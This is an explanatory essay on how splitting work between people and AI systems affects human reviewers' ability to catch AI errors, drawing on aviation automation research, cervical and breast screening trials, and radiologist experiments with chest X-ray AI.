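# How dividing tasks between people and AI affects people's ability to catch AI errors

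## Ways of dividing a task, and what a person needs to catch an error

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the final safeguard against the harm such systems can do. How well it works depends partly on how much of the task the person still sees. When an AI does most of a task, the part left for people, called the residual task, can be very small, such as a single region of a scan or one sentence of a translation. A piece that small can look fine by itself but be wrong because of something elsewhere in the scan or translation.

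A 1995 air crash is a good example, though the machine involved was simple. The crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted their flight computer to take them straight to Rozo, a radio beacon near the airport. They entered R, the identifier on their chart, but in the computer's database R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk on how pilots lose track of their situation, Mica Endsley says the crew took more than a minute to notice. They turned back towards the right course but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close the ground was, and hit a mountain.

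Anyone checking the letter against the chart would have approved it. Only someone who also knew what the database held or where the aircraft was heading could have seen the error. Here, "context" means information of this kind, which bears on a judgment but lies outside the fragment being judged.

### Three divisions of labour

A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans could divide the work in three ways. It could split by case, with the AI handling some patients' scans entirely and radiologists reading the others from start to finish. This requires a routing rule to decide which scans go to a person, usually based on the AI's own confidence. The hospital could also split within a case, with the AI searching every scan and highlighting suspect regions, and the radiologist judging only those regions. In the third arrangement, called draft and check, the AI would write a complete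 report on each patient and a radiologist would review it.

These arrangements hide different errors. With splitting by case, radiologists have the full context of every scan they read, but nobody looks at the AI's share, so nobody catches its confident mistakes. With splitting within a case, a radiologist has some contact with every patient but never gets to judge a bleed that the AI failed to highlight. With draft and check, the reviewer can open the whole scan, which makes this arrangement seem safest, but they may not do so, and they see the AI's answer before forming their own.

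Real workplaces mix the three ways of dividing a task. A hospital might let the AI clear the easy scans and draft reports on the rest, so a doctor would check the AI's work for only some patients.

### Three kinds of context

The most obvious kind of information a person needs to catch an error is the rest of the item, such as the other slices of the scan, the patient's record or the paragraphs around a sentence. A second kind is what the AI looked at, which steps it took and what it discarded. A reviewer who knows that the AI never had the patient's earlier scans has reason to doubt a finding of "no change".

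The third kind is what the check is for, which is easy to overlook. If the AI's flags only decide which scan a radiologist reads first, a missing flag delays the reading, but if unflagged scans get no further look, it could lead to a patient's death. Reviewers need to know which system they are working in to judge how carefully to look.

A person needs more than context to catch an error. Gaube and colleagues say that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying it and whether the available interventions work. Context mostly affects the first. Some errors also can't be found by looking at one case, however much context the person has. If an AI treats one group of patients worse than another, each decision may look defensible, and the pattern appears only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues assign the task of finding such patterns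 to people who monitor the system over days or weeks.

### Catch rate and team accuracy

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects or flags. Team accuracy is the share of cases that are correct after both the AI and the person have finished. One can rise while the other falls.

Suppose a clinic has a reviewer check an AI's answers on 100 cases. The AI gets 20 wrong, and the reviewer catches 12 of them. The clinic then buys a better AI that gets only 5 of 100 wrong. The reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches 1. In each period, the reviewer also changes 2 correct answers to wrong ones. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical batch of unusual cases on which the better AI does badly.

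| | AI errors | Errors caught | Catch rate | Right answers spoiled | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 20 | 12 | 60% | 2 | 90 |
| Better AI | 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 94 |
| Better AI, unusual batch | 20 | 4 | 20% | 2 | 82 |

Team accuracy is 1 − *e*(1 − *c*) − *s*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the catch rate, and *s* is the share of all cases in which the reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. The catch rate fell by two thirds, but accuracy rose because uncaught errors fell from 8 to 4.

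The purchase clearly helps on an ordinary day, when four more patients in every hundred get the right answer. But the reviewer no longer contributes anything, since the better AI alone would have scored 95. The clinic has also lost much of its protection against a bad day. When the AI makes 20 errors, the new arrangement produces 82 correct answers, compared with 90 under the old one. That result, in the last row, matters to anyone who wants people in the process as a safeguard, and team accuracy on ordinary days doesn't reveal it.

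The catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects every answer catches 100% of the errors. It should be reported with the number of correct answers the reviewer rejected.

A much-cited survey of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, overall, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs did worse than the better partner where the AI outperformed the person, and better where it didn't. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a polemic against the phrase "human in the loop", argues from this survey that improving the models may make outcomes worse. It might, but the finding doesn't show that, because it compares pairs with the better partner alone and not with earlier pairs. If an AI scores 95 alone and a person working with it scores 94, the pair does worse than the AI but still better than an earlier pair that scored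 90.

### What process control and aviation found

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation in industrial plants and cockpits leaves people with the wrong tasks. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, leaving the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody designed as a job. Since the easy parts are usually the ones automated, the remaining work can become harder than it was.

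Bainbridge argues that an operator running a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of it, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, which will be useful for the next decision. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system hasn't had that time and can act only on minimal information, even with every dial in view.

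Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer decides by methods, or at a speed, that people can't follow, an operator who disagrees with it can't trace the disagreement to a particular step. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. It is odd to rely on human judgment for this check when the organisation probably installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job.

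*Ironies of Automation* draws on other people's studies and on practice. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported an experiment on the same problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. A person is out of the loop when a machine monitors a system, acts on it and checks the result without them. Participants worked on navigation problems with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. The experiment compared five levels of control: participants decided everything themselves, the program gave advice, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they vetoed it, or it made the decisions while they watched. The program then failed, and all the participants had to work without it.

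People who had been watching took longer to reach decisions after the failure than people who had been deciding by hand. They also scored lower on situation awareness, Endsley's term for perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. They had still taken in the basic facts but were worse at understanding what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from active to passive processing, and *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) applies the same explanation to drivers who watch the road while the car steers.

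This result counts somewhat against the idea that people miss errors because they lack context, since the watchers had the information but got less out of it. If the same is true of AI review, showing a reviewer the whole document may achieve little unless the reviewer has to work with it. The experiment also measured how quickly people took over from a system that had visibly stopped. Gaube and colleagues call this handover and treat it as a separate goal from detecting errors. A slow handover is therefore only indirect evidence about whether people would notice a wrong answer from a system that is still running.

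In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had thirty students eliminate coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen, under ten levels of automation. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each, and the students had to continue by hand. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was happening. While the automation was working, students did best when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They eliminated fewer boxes when they and the computer devised the strategy jointly. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, found that people recovered less well from a failure when they had not been helping to carry out the task, but that they were more aware of the situation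 when the machine chose between options. Giving people more of the task therefore makes them busier and does not reliably make them more aware of it.

This may only partly apply to someone reviewing AI output at a desk. Wilson and colleagues object that the loop is a bad metaphor for that work, because a plant operator turns a valve and sees the pressure change, whereas a person who approves a decision about a stranger often never learns how it turned out. Their objection seems right, though the desk reviewer usually has no emergency to deal with, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Without feedback, however, a reviewer can miss the same kind of error for years and never find out.

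### Other reasons people miss errors

Kaber and Endsley list lost awareness as one of several things that go wrong when people supervise machines. At least four other causes can make a person miss an error, and an observer could not tell those misses from ones caused by missing context.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer because the AI gave it. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of this, but it had failed, and according to Kaber and Endsley they did not check the setting themselves. The information was already available in the cockpit, so it is not clear that more information would have saved anyone.

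Fatigue and the rarity of errors both make people worse at catching them, and the two tend to occur together. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Fatigue, one cause of this, builds up over a shift, and a break should relieve it. Rarity, the other cause, has an effect from the first minute, because someone who expects no errors looks less carefully, however fresh they are. Bainbridge warned that planting fake errors to counter this would teach operators to distrust the system. Requiring people to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

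The problem of rare errors also gets worse as the machine improves. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes Endsley's later statement that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they have to take over. The falling catch rate in the clinic example assumed a similar effect.

Operators who only monitor also lose skill, though more slowly. They get worse at manual control, and they forget how the process works because they seldom need to recall it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned through manual work, which the next generation would not have. A reviewer who has lost the necessary skill, or never had it, can miss an error even with the complete file open.

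The right remedy depends on why a reviewer misses errors. Rest breaks don't help a reviewer who has only half the document. A reviewer who trusts the AI completely won't catch more errors by being shown the whole document, and the extra reading might even tire them sooner.

### A test for missing context

Missed errors can be attributed to missing context, rather than to these other causes, only if context varies while the AI's advice and the reviewer's workload stay fixed. An ideal experiment would randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same cases and AI answers, including the same wrong ones, at the same pace. One group would see only the fragment, and the other would also see the surrounding material. Trust, tiredness, skill and the rarity of errors should then be about equal in both groups. If the group with context catches more errors without changing more right answers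 to wrong ones, the improvement can be attributed to context.

Holding the workload fixed is the hard part, because context takes time to read. If everyone has equal time per case, people who read the surrounding material have less time for the fragment. If time is unlimited, they do more work than the others, and any improvement might come from the extra effort. Bainbridge mentions a study in which added work made a system perform worse with computer help than without it, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

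If context makes no difference to how many errors reviewers catch, it may have been irrelevant to those errors, or the reviewers may have looked at it and taken in little, as the watchers did in the 1995 experiment. That experiment didn't isolate the effect of context, because changing how much of the deciding people did also changed what the machine did. Most changes in real workplaces are even harder to interpret, since a new system usually brings a different AI, a different screen and a different pace at once. Comparing such a workplace before and after can show that people now miss more errors, but not that missing context is the reason.

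## Cancer screening: reading selected fragments and reading selected cases

Long before deep learning, machines selected which parts of a cervical smear people should examine. In the 2000s, a British trial tested this practice on samples from more than 70,000 women. One of the machines could also exclude whole slides from human review, so the trial offers evidence on dividing work both within a case and by case.

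A smear is a sample of cells from the cervix that a laboratory fixes to a glass slide. To read it by hand, a cytoscreener (a technician who specialises in spotting abnormal cells) searches the whole slide under a microscope, overlapping each view with the last so that cells at the edge of one view sit nearer the middle of the next. In the English programme of the time, a colleague then spent about 90 seconds looking over each slide that seemed normal, and senior staff re-read those that seemed abnormal.

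Two imaging systems changed the first of these steps. The ThinPrep Imaging System scans each slide and picks 22 fields of view, and a motorised microscope takes the screener from one to the next. FocalPoint picks ten fields of view and also ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It can mark up to a quarter of the slides as needing no human reading.

On both systems, a screener who suspects something abnormal in any field must search the whole slide. FocalPoint also requires a full search if the screener doubts that the sample is good enough to judge (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011, *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*). If neither problem comes up, the screener can report the slide as normal after viewing only ten fields, unless it is among the 15% of normal slides that the system selects for a further check. Screeners therefore see the surroundings only after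 they already suspect something, so context can help them confirm or dismiss a suspicion but can't prompt one.

### The MAVARIC trial

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared hand reading with machine-guided reading at one large laboratory in Manchester between 2006 and 2009, using samples from 72,837 women. Screeners read 24,566 of the slides by hand only and the other 48,271 both ways, first with a machine and then by hand. The hand-only group was included mainly so that nobody reading a slide by hand could tell whether it had already been through a machine.

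Doctors acted on whichever of the two readings was worse. They referred women with marked changes for a close examination of the cervix and, where necessary, a biopsy. They generally did the same for women with mild changes who also tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. The trial could therefore compare the readings with actual disease. Its main target was moderate or worse precancer (CIN2+), the stage at which doctors treat. Of the women whose slides screeners read both ways, 707 had CIN2+.

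| Women with CIN2+ | Guided reading positive | Guided reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hand reading positive | 577 | 83 |
| Hand reading negative | 31 | 16 |

Guided reading identified 608 of these women and hand reading 660, a ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The trial's executive summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, but the full results and the formula behind them give 0.89. Kitchener and colleagues had decided in advance that guided reading should lose less than five percentage points of sensitivity, the share of diseased women a test identifies. If hand reading finds 79% of disease, as earlier research suggested, guided reading lost 6.3 points.

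In return, the laboratory's screeners read 60–80% more slides a day. They read 66 with ThinPrep and 75 with FocalPoint, compared with about 40 by hand.

The gap between the two kinds of first reading was probably wider than 8%, because both methods included a quick second look across the whole of each slide that seemed normal. After guided reading, this second look caught 232 slides that ended up with an abnormal result, compared with 176 after hand reading. Guided reading therefore did worse even though someone saw the whole slide in both arms, if only for a minute and a half.

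MAVARIC took place in a single laboratory, and other studies of the same machines had more favourable results. Kitchener and colleagues describe a Scottish evaluation that randomly allocated about 110,000 samples to manual or ThinPrep reading and found high-grade abnormalities at similar rates, 1.38% and 1.45% respectively. But it counted abnormal slides rather than confirmed disease, and nobody read the same slide both ways, so MAVARIC is the better test of whether people miss disease. Many of the earlier favourable studies had even weaker designs, such as comparing one period with the next.

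### Abnormal cells that screeners saw and passed

In guided reading, a screener cannot find abnormal cells if the machine selects the wrong fields, but this explained only a minority of the missed cases that were reviewed. Two cytopathologists and the trial's laboratory coordinator re-examined 61 of the 83 slides on which only guided reading had missed disease. In 46 of them, the abnormal cells were in the fields that the screener had looked at. In the other 15 they were not, and FocalPoint had marked six of those slides as needing no reading. The machine had therefore shown the abnormality in 46 of the 55 slides on which a screener had looked at selected fields.

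The reviewers had an easier job than the screeners, though. They didn't know the earlier results, but every slide they read came from a woman with disease, including the ten that the trial mixed in as controls. In ordinary screening, only one or two slides in a hundred come from women with disease, so some of the 46 may have been much harder to recognise in routine work. Still, Kitchener and colleagues cite a similar review by Halford and colleagues, in which 31 of 37 misses had abnormal cells in the fields, so the pattern doesn't seem limited to Manchester.

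In 39 of the 46 readings, the reviewers looked for reasons why trained people had passed over abnormal cells that were in front of them. Nine readings had very few cells in the fields, and six had dark, crowded clumps that are hard to interpret. In seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. For another nine, the reviewers found no reason.

The cells at the edge are the best evidence that cutting up the slide did harm in itself, because someone reading the slide by hand would have moved through overlapping views and seen those cells nearer the middle. Edge cells account for fewer than one in five of these misses. The reviewers also thought that poor preparations were harder to interpret when the screener couldn't compare the cells with the rest of the slide. This is plausible, because it is easier to tell that a cell looks odd after seeing its neighbours, but the trial never tested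 the reviewers' opinion by varying the surroundings alone.

Guided readers may also have missed disease because they read faster. In timed observations, a first reading took about 5.3 minutes by hand, 1.6 minutes with FocalPoint and 1.3 minutes with ThinPrep. The guided readings allowed roughly ten seconds per field with FocalPoint and three and a half with ThinPrep, so if speed were the only cause, FocalPoint readers should have missed less. On routine samples they did no better. Guided reading found 90% as much disease as hand reading with FocalPoint and 92% as much with ThinPrep, a difference well within chance. This is a weak test, because the two systems use different slide preparations and the trial was too small to compare them properly. FocalPoint readers also saw fewer fields, so they had less of the slide to go on.

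All five screeners who used the machines strongly agreed that the work was more monotonous than hand reading, and four of them found it easier to concentrate by hand. The monotony may well have made them less vigilant, as it does in other monitoring work. Kitchener and colleagues doubted that inexperience was to blame, because disagreements between the two methods were spread evenly over three years. This argument would be stronger if the screeners had been learning from their mistakes. One screener asked for training that would show staff whether they were making errors. Another suggestion from the survey was for screeners to look at mismatches as they arose, but the protocol did not allow it.

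The trial's figures also suggest a possibility that the paper doesn't pursue, which is that guided readers may have been less willing to call anything abnormal. They missed 52 more women with CIN2+ than hand readers did, but they also raised 260 fewer false alarms among women who had no disease that needed treatment. A higher threshold for "abnormal" would produce both changes even if the readers had not become any worse at seeing abnormalities. Even so, the extra referrals from hand reading found enough disease to be worth making.

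The two ways of reading differed in surroundings, pace, tedium and perhaps threshold, and also in staff, because a wider pool of people did the hand reading. MAVARIC therefore shows that trained people do not always recognise the right fragment when it is put in front of them. Lost context probably caused some of the misses, most clearly those at the edges of fields, but how many is unknown.

### Taking whole slides away

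FocalPoint's "no further review" category splits the work by case. Kitchener and colleagues could check how well this would have worked because screeners had also read every slide in the category by hand.

Ranking data were available for 20,882 slides, of which FocalPoint had marked 4,569 (22%) for no further review. Those 4,569 slides accounted for 10 of the group's 321 cases of CIN2+ (3.1%), including four of severe precancer or worse. Among routine samples, which exclude women already under follow-up, slides marked for no further review accounted for 2 of 222 cases (less than 1%).

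During the trial, a screener still quickly checked the marked slides by hand. The screener classed 26 of them as other than normal, and the worst disease behind any of these was CIN1, a mild change that doctors usually leave alone. A brief human check of the machine's confident decisions would therefore have given little protection against its serious mistakes, even though the checker could see the whole slide.

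Splitting by case lost about 3% of disease, compared with 8% for guided reading, which shows people fragments, but guided reading also saved more work. Reading 60–80% more slides in a day means spending about 40% less time on each. To save that much by removing slides, the laboratory would have had to discard FocalPoint's next-lowest group as well, for a total of 39% of slides. It would then have lost 28 of the 321 cases, or 8.7%, and splitting by case would have had no advantage. On routine samples alone, some advantage remains, with a loss of 5% compared with 9% for guided reading.

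These comparisons are rough, rest on small numbers of cases, and count only disease that the trial detected. They suggest that splitting by case works well as long as the machine removes only the cases that are easiest for it, and that the benefit shrinks as it removes more.

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against guided reading but thought "no further review" deserved further consideration. Gilham, Sargent and colleagues (2018) report in *HPV testing compared with routine cytology in cervical screening* that the UK's National Screening Committee later recommended that HPV testing replace the reading of cells as the first test. If people then read only the slides of women who test positive, this also divides the work by case, based on the HPV result.

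### Better results with deep learning

Newer software has produced much better results, including in systems that direct people to small parts of a slide. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) followed a programme for about 700,000 women in Hubei, China. The system displayed the 20 most suspicious image patches from each slide and a score for the whole slide. Technicians classified the slides that the system flagged as abnormal and briefly looked at the others. Cytologists also read 98,549 of the slides under an ordinary microscope, and the AI-assisted method was 5.8% more sensitive for CIN2+ than these manual readings.

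The comparison is biased in the AI's favour. The cytologists re-read every slide that the AI had called abnormal but only a tenth of those it had called normal, so most of the disease it missed could not be detected. Among the slides that both examined, the AI classified one woman with CIN2+ as normal, while the cytologists classified 23 as normal. Adjusting the AI's count for the sampling gives about ten, still fewer than 23, but an estimate from one case is unreliable.

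*Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) compared ways of combining the person and the software. In the experiment, 108 certified cytopathologists read 1,620 stored slides in four modes. In second reading, as the term is normally used, people judge the slide before they see the AI's result. In concurrent reading, they have the result from the start. In triage, the AI sorts the slides first.

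| Mode | What the person has | Median time per slide | Gain in sensitivity | Gain in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | The slide | 200 seconds | – | – |
| Second | The slide, then the AI's result | 235 seconds | 20.2% | 13.2% |
| Concurrent | The slide and the AI's result together | 53 seconds | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Triage | Slides that the AI has already sorted | 130 seconds | 16.7% | 22.3% |

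The gains are measured against unassisted readers, who had a sensitivity of 66.2% and a specificity of 72.5% (the share of normal slides they correctly called normal). People found the most disease when they had worked through the slide themselves before seeing the AI's answer, which is consistent with the concern about lost context. But the advantage over concurrent reading was small, and this approach took about three minutes longer per slide. A laboratory short of staff might reasonably use that time to read other women's slides.

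In a 2026 trial, also in China, Xue tested less experienced readers on slides from 1,920 women. Four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read each slide twice, four weeks apart, once under a microscope and once as a digital image with deep-learning assistance. Assistance raised their sensitivity from 71.3% to 85.7%, while specificity was about the same (85.1% unaided and 86.5% assisted). Reading time fell from 175 seconds to 31. The software guided the readers' attention to parts of the slide, and at that pace they can hardly have searched the rest as they would have without it.

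ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) also reports that the software alone had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 84.0%. The assisted readers did much better than unaided readers but found less than the software would have alone. They must have overruled it on some slides where it was right, much as the Manchester screeners passed over abnormal cells the machine had shown them. They also dismissed some of its false alarms. These averages don't show the readers' catch rate.

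With narrow reading, readers detected less disease in Manchester but more in China. Improvements in the software must explain part of the difference. The readers in China also had more room to improve, since they missed about three in ten abnormal slides, or more, when working alone in both of Xue's studies. The 2026 trial also measured success against expert consensus, which can be wrong about whether a woman has disease, whereas MAVARIC used the results of examinations and biopsies.

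Another difference may matter more for the question of context. ThinPrep displayed 22 fields from every slide, normal or not, so screeners learned almost nothing from the fact that a field had been selected. The Hubei system added a score for the slide, which gives the person information about what the software found and a reason to look again at a patch that seems unremarkable. The score may also encourage over-reliance, which a gain in average sensitivity could hide. FocalPoint supplied a ranking for each slide, but its readers did no better than ThinPrep's, which is a reason for caution about the benefit of such scores.

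### Whole mammograms in the MASAI trial

Breast screening provides the largest recent test of sorting whole examinations. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. MASAI, a trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a process in which AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists had all the images and the AI's score, plus the AI's marks on suspicious areas in higher-scoring examinations.

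The AI decided only whether an examination got one reader or two, so unlike in "no further review", it never cleared anyone by itself. The number of readings fell by 44%, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading.

Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which a trial like MAVARIC can't count. In the MASAI trial, whose results *The Lancet* published in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than about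 18% with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI is good evidence that a health service can cut human readings by nearly half without missing more cancers, as long as a radiologist still reads every examination in full. It is weaker evidence about why this works, because the AI did three things that could each have produced the gain: it selected which examinations got a second reader, showed radiologists how suspicious each examination was, and marked where to look. No group of radiologists in the trial saw only the marked areas.

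## Doctors with and without the patient's history

A chest X-ray can show a pale patch in a lung that might be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. If not, it is more likely to be blood, which makes cancer more likely too. The cough is context that the image doesn't show.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) separately varied how much readers knew about the patient and whether they had access to AI. None of the screening trials varied what readers knew about the patient, so this experiment comes much closer to properly testing whether missing context is what makes people worse at working with AI.

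### Four ways of reading an X-ray

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed cases from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. Every radiologist saw the X-ray and, depending on random assignment, also got the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and any laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several conditions.

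Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. The other 35 read 50 patients without AI and then the same 50 with it.

Measuring accuracy was difficult because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to judge every case, and counted a condition as present if the experts' average probability was above 50%. Participants also gave probabilities, so a radiologist who said 30% for a condition the experts judged absent made an error of 0.30. The main results cover two broad conditions, patches in the lungs and abnormalities in or around the heart.

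| What the radiologist had | Average error |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 |
| X-ray, AI and history | 0.221 |

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which is probably not due to chance. Seeing the AI's predictions made no reliable difference, even though the AI, CheXpert, was better on its own than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from patients without it. The radiologists' answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, so they hadn't ignored it.

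The benefit of history is uncertain. The Mount Sinai experts had read the history too, which may be why participants who had it agreed with them more. When Agarwal and colleagues instead scored the answers against the judgments of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit disappeared. That comparison could hide a real benefit, because people who lack the history will be wrong about the cases that it settles. But the benefit also fell to 0.004, which could easily be chance, when the analysis included only cases on which the experts' average was clearly above or below 50%. History seems to help a little, mostly with ambiguous images.

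If doctors accept bad AI advice because they lack the patient's history, giving them the history should reduce their error more when they have AI than when they don't. In the experiment, history reduced radiologists' error by about the same amount in both cases, 0.009 without AI and 0.008 with it. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the reduction with AI could have been zero or twice the reduction without it. The experiment also measured average error, not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, so history might have helped them catch some of those mistakes without changing the average much.

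The doctors had no time limit, and having the patient's history added about eight seconds to a reading of roughly two and a half minutes. Some of the history's benefit might come from that extra time, but probably not much.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it made radiologists more accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The drop in accuracy is odd, because extra information should never make people less accurate on average if they combine it properly with what they already know.

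Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how radiologists revise their opinions. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives this prediction to patients who have the condition than to patients who don't. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own opinion (*d* = 1), and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight (estimated *d* = 0.88) but gave the AI's evidence much less (estimated *b* = 0.26). The paper calls this underweighting "automation neglect".

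In the version of the model of their behavior that best fits the data, radiologists also mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as if it came from an independent source. The prediction is based on the same X-ray they examine, so they have already seen much of what the AI has found.

Suppose that 15% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, which is odds of 0.43. The AI also estimates 30%. This looks like evidence for the condition, because the odds are about 2.4 times those for a typical patient. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its estimate adds nothing and the radiologist should stay at 30%. Giving the estimate full weight as new evidence would multiply the radiologist's odds by 2.4 and raise the probability to about 51%. Giving it a weight of 0.26 would raise the probability to 35%.

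Now suppose the AI estimates 2% for another patient with a similar shadow, because of a feature of the image that the radiologist overlooked. This evidence is new to the radiologist, who should lower their estimate from 30% to about 5%.

| | AI says 30%, from the same shadow | AI says 2%, from something overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 30% | 5% |
| Treats the AI as new evidence, full weight | 51% | 5% |
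| Treats the AI as new evidence, weight of 0.26 | 35% | 20% |

(For simplicity, the example sets *d* to 1.) The bottom row resembles what the radiologists did. When the AI was confident, they moved their assessments in the right direction but not far enough, and when it wasn't, they changed assessments they should have left unchanged.

The example also shows why just teaching radiologists to trust the AI more could be a mistake. That would fix the second patient's diagnosis but make the first patient's worse, because underweighting the AI limits the damage from counting its evidence twice. Automation neglect also can't be the full explanation for why AI didn't help on average, although a conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, gives it as the reason. In the model, a radiologist whose only fault was automation neglect would gain less from the AI than they should but would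 never be worse off with it.

Radiologists may also change with practice, which an experiment of this length can't reveal. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned to trust the AI as much as it deserved, or they may have come to rely on it too much. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, because they don't show how often the AI was right. Patient mortality didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but radiologists could miss many clots, or diagnose many where there were none, without noticeably affecting that rate.

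### The AI, the doctor or both

If radiologists combine AI predictions badly with their own evidence, it might be better not to show them the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best routing rule for patches in the lungs. For each level of the AI's prediction, the rule could assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's prediction. To find the best rule, they weighed the cost of wrong decisions against the radiologist's fee of about $10 a patient.

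The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to about half, and in most of these the radiologist should work without the AI. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would use the AI's help far more often.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study, also favours routing. It compared ways of checking chest X-rays for signs of a severe form of lung failure. Physicians alone had an accuracy of 0.808 and the AI alone 0.847. When the AI read first and passed cases to a physician if it was unsure, accuracy rose to 0.869, with the AI deciding up to 79% of cases. The improvement over the AI alone is small enough that it could be due to chance, but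 the arrangement did well without a physician reading every case.

Both results concern team accuracy, and with this routing nobody checks the cases given to the AI. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the AI makes fewer mistakes on those cases than radiologists would, as it did in the experiment when it was confident that a condition was absent. It is less worthwhile if a hospital changes its scanners or starts to see different patients and the AI becomes confidently wrong.

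### Rajpurkar and Topol's separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, drew a general lesson from this line of research. In a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, he and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that hospitals should stop having AI and radiologists do the same job together and should give them separate roles. (Rajpurkar also co-founded a company that sells AI for radiology, as Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* mentions.) They described three arrangements:

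- **AI first.** The AI does the first part of the work, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist reads the image, and the AI turns the findings into a report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

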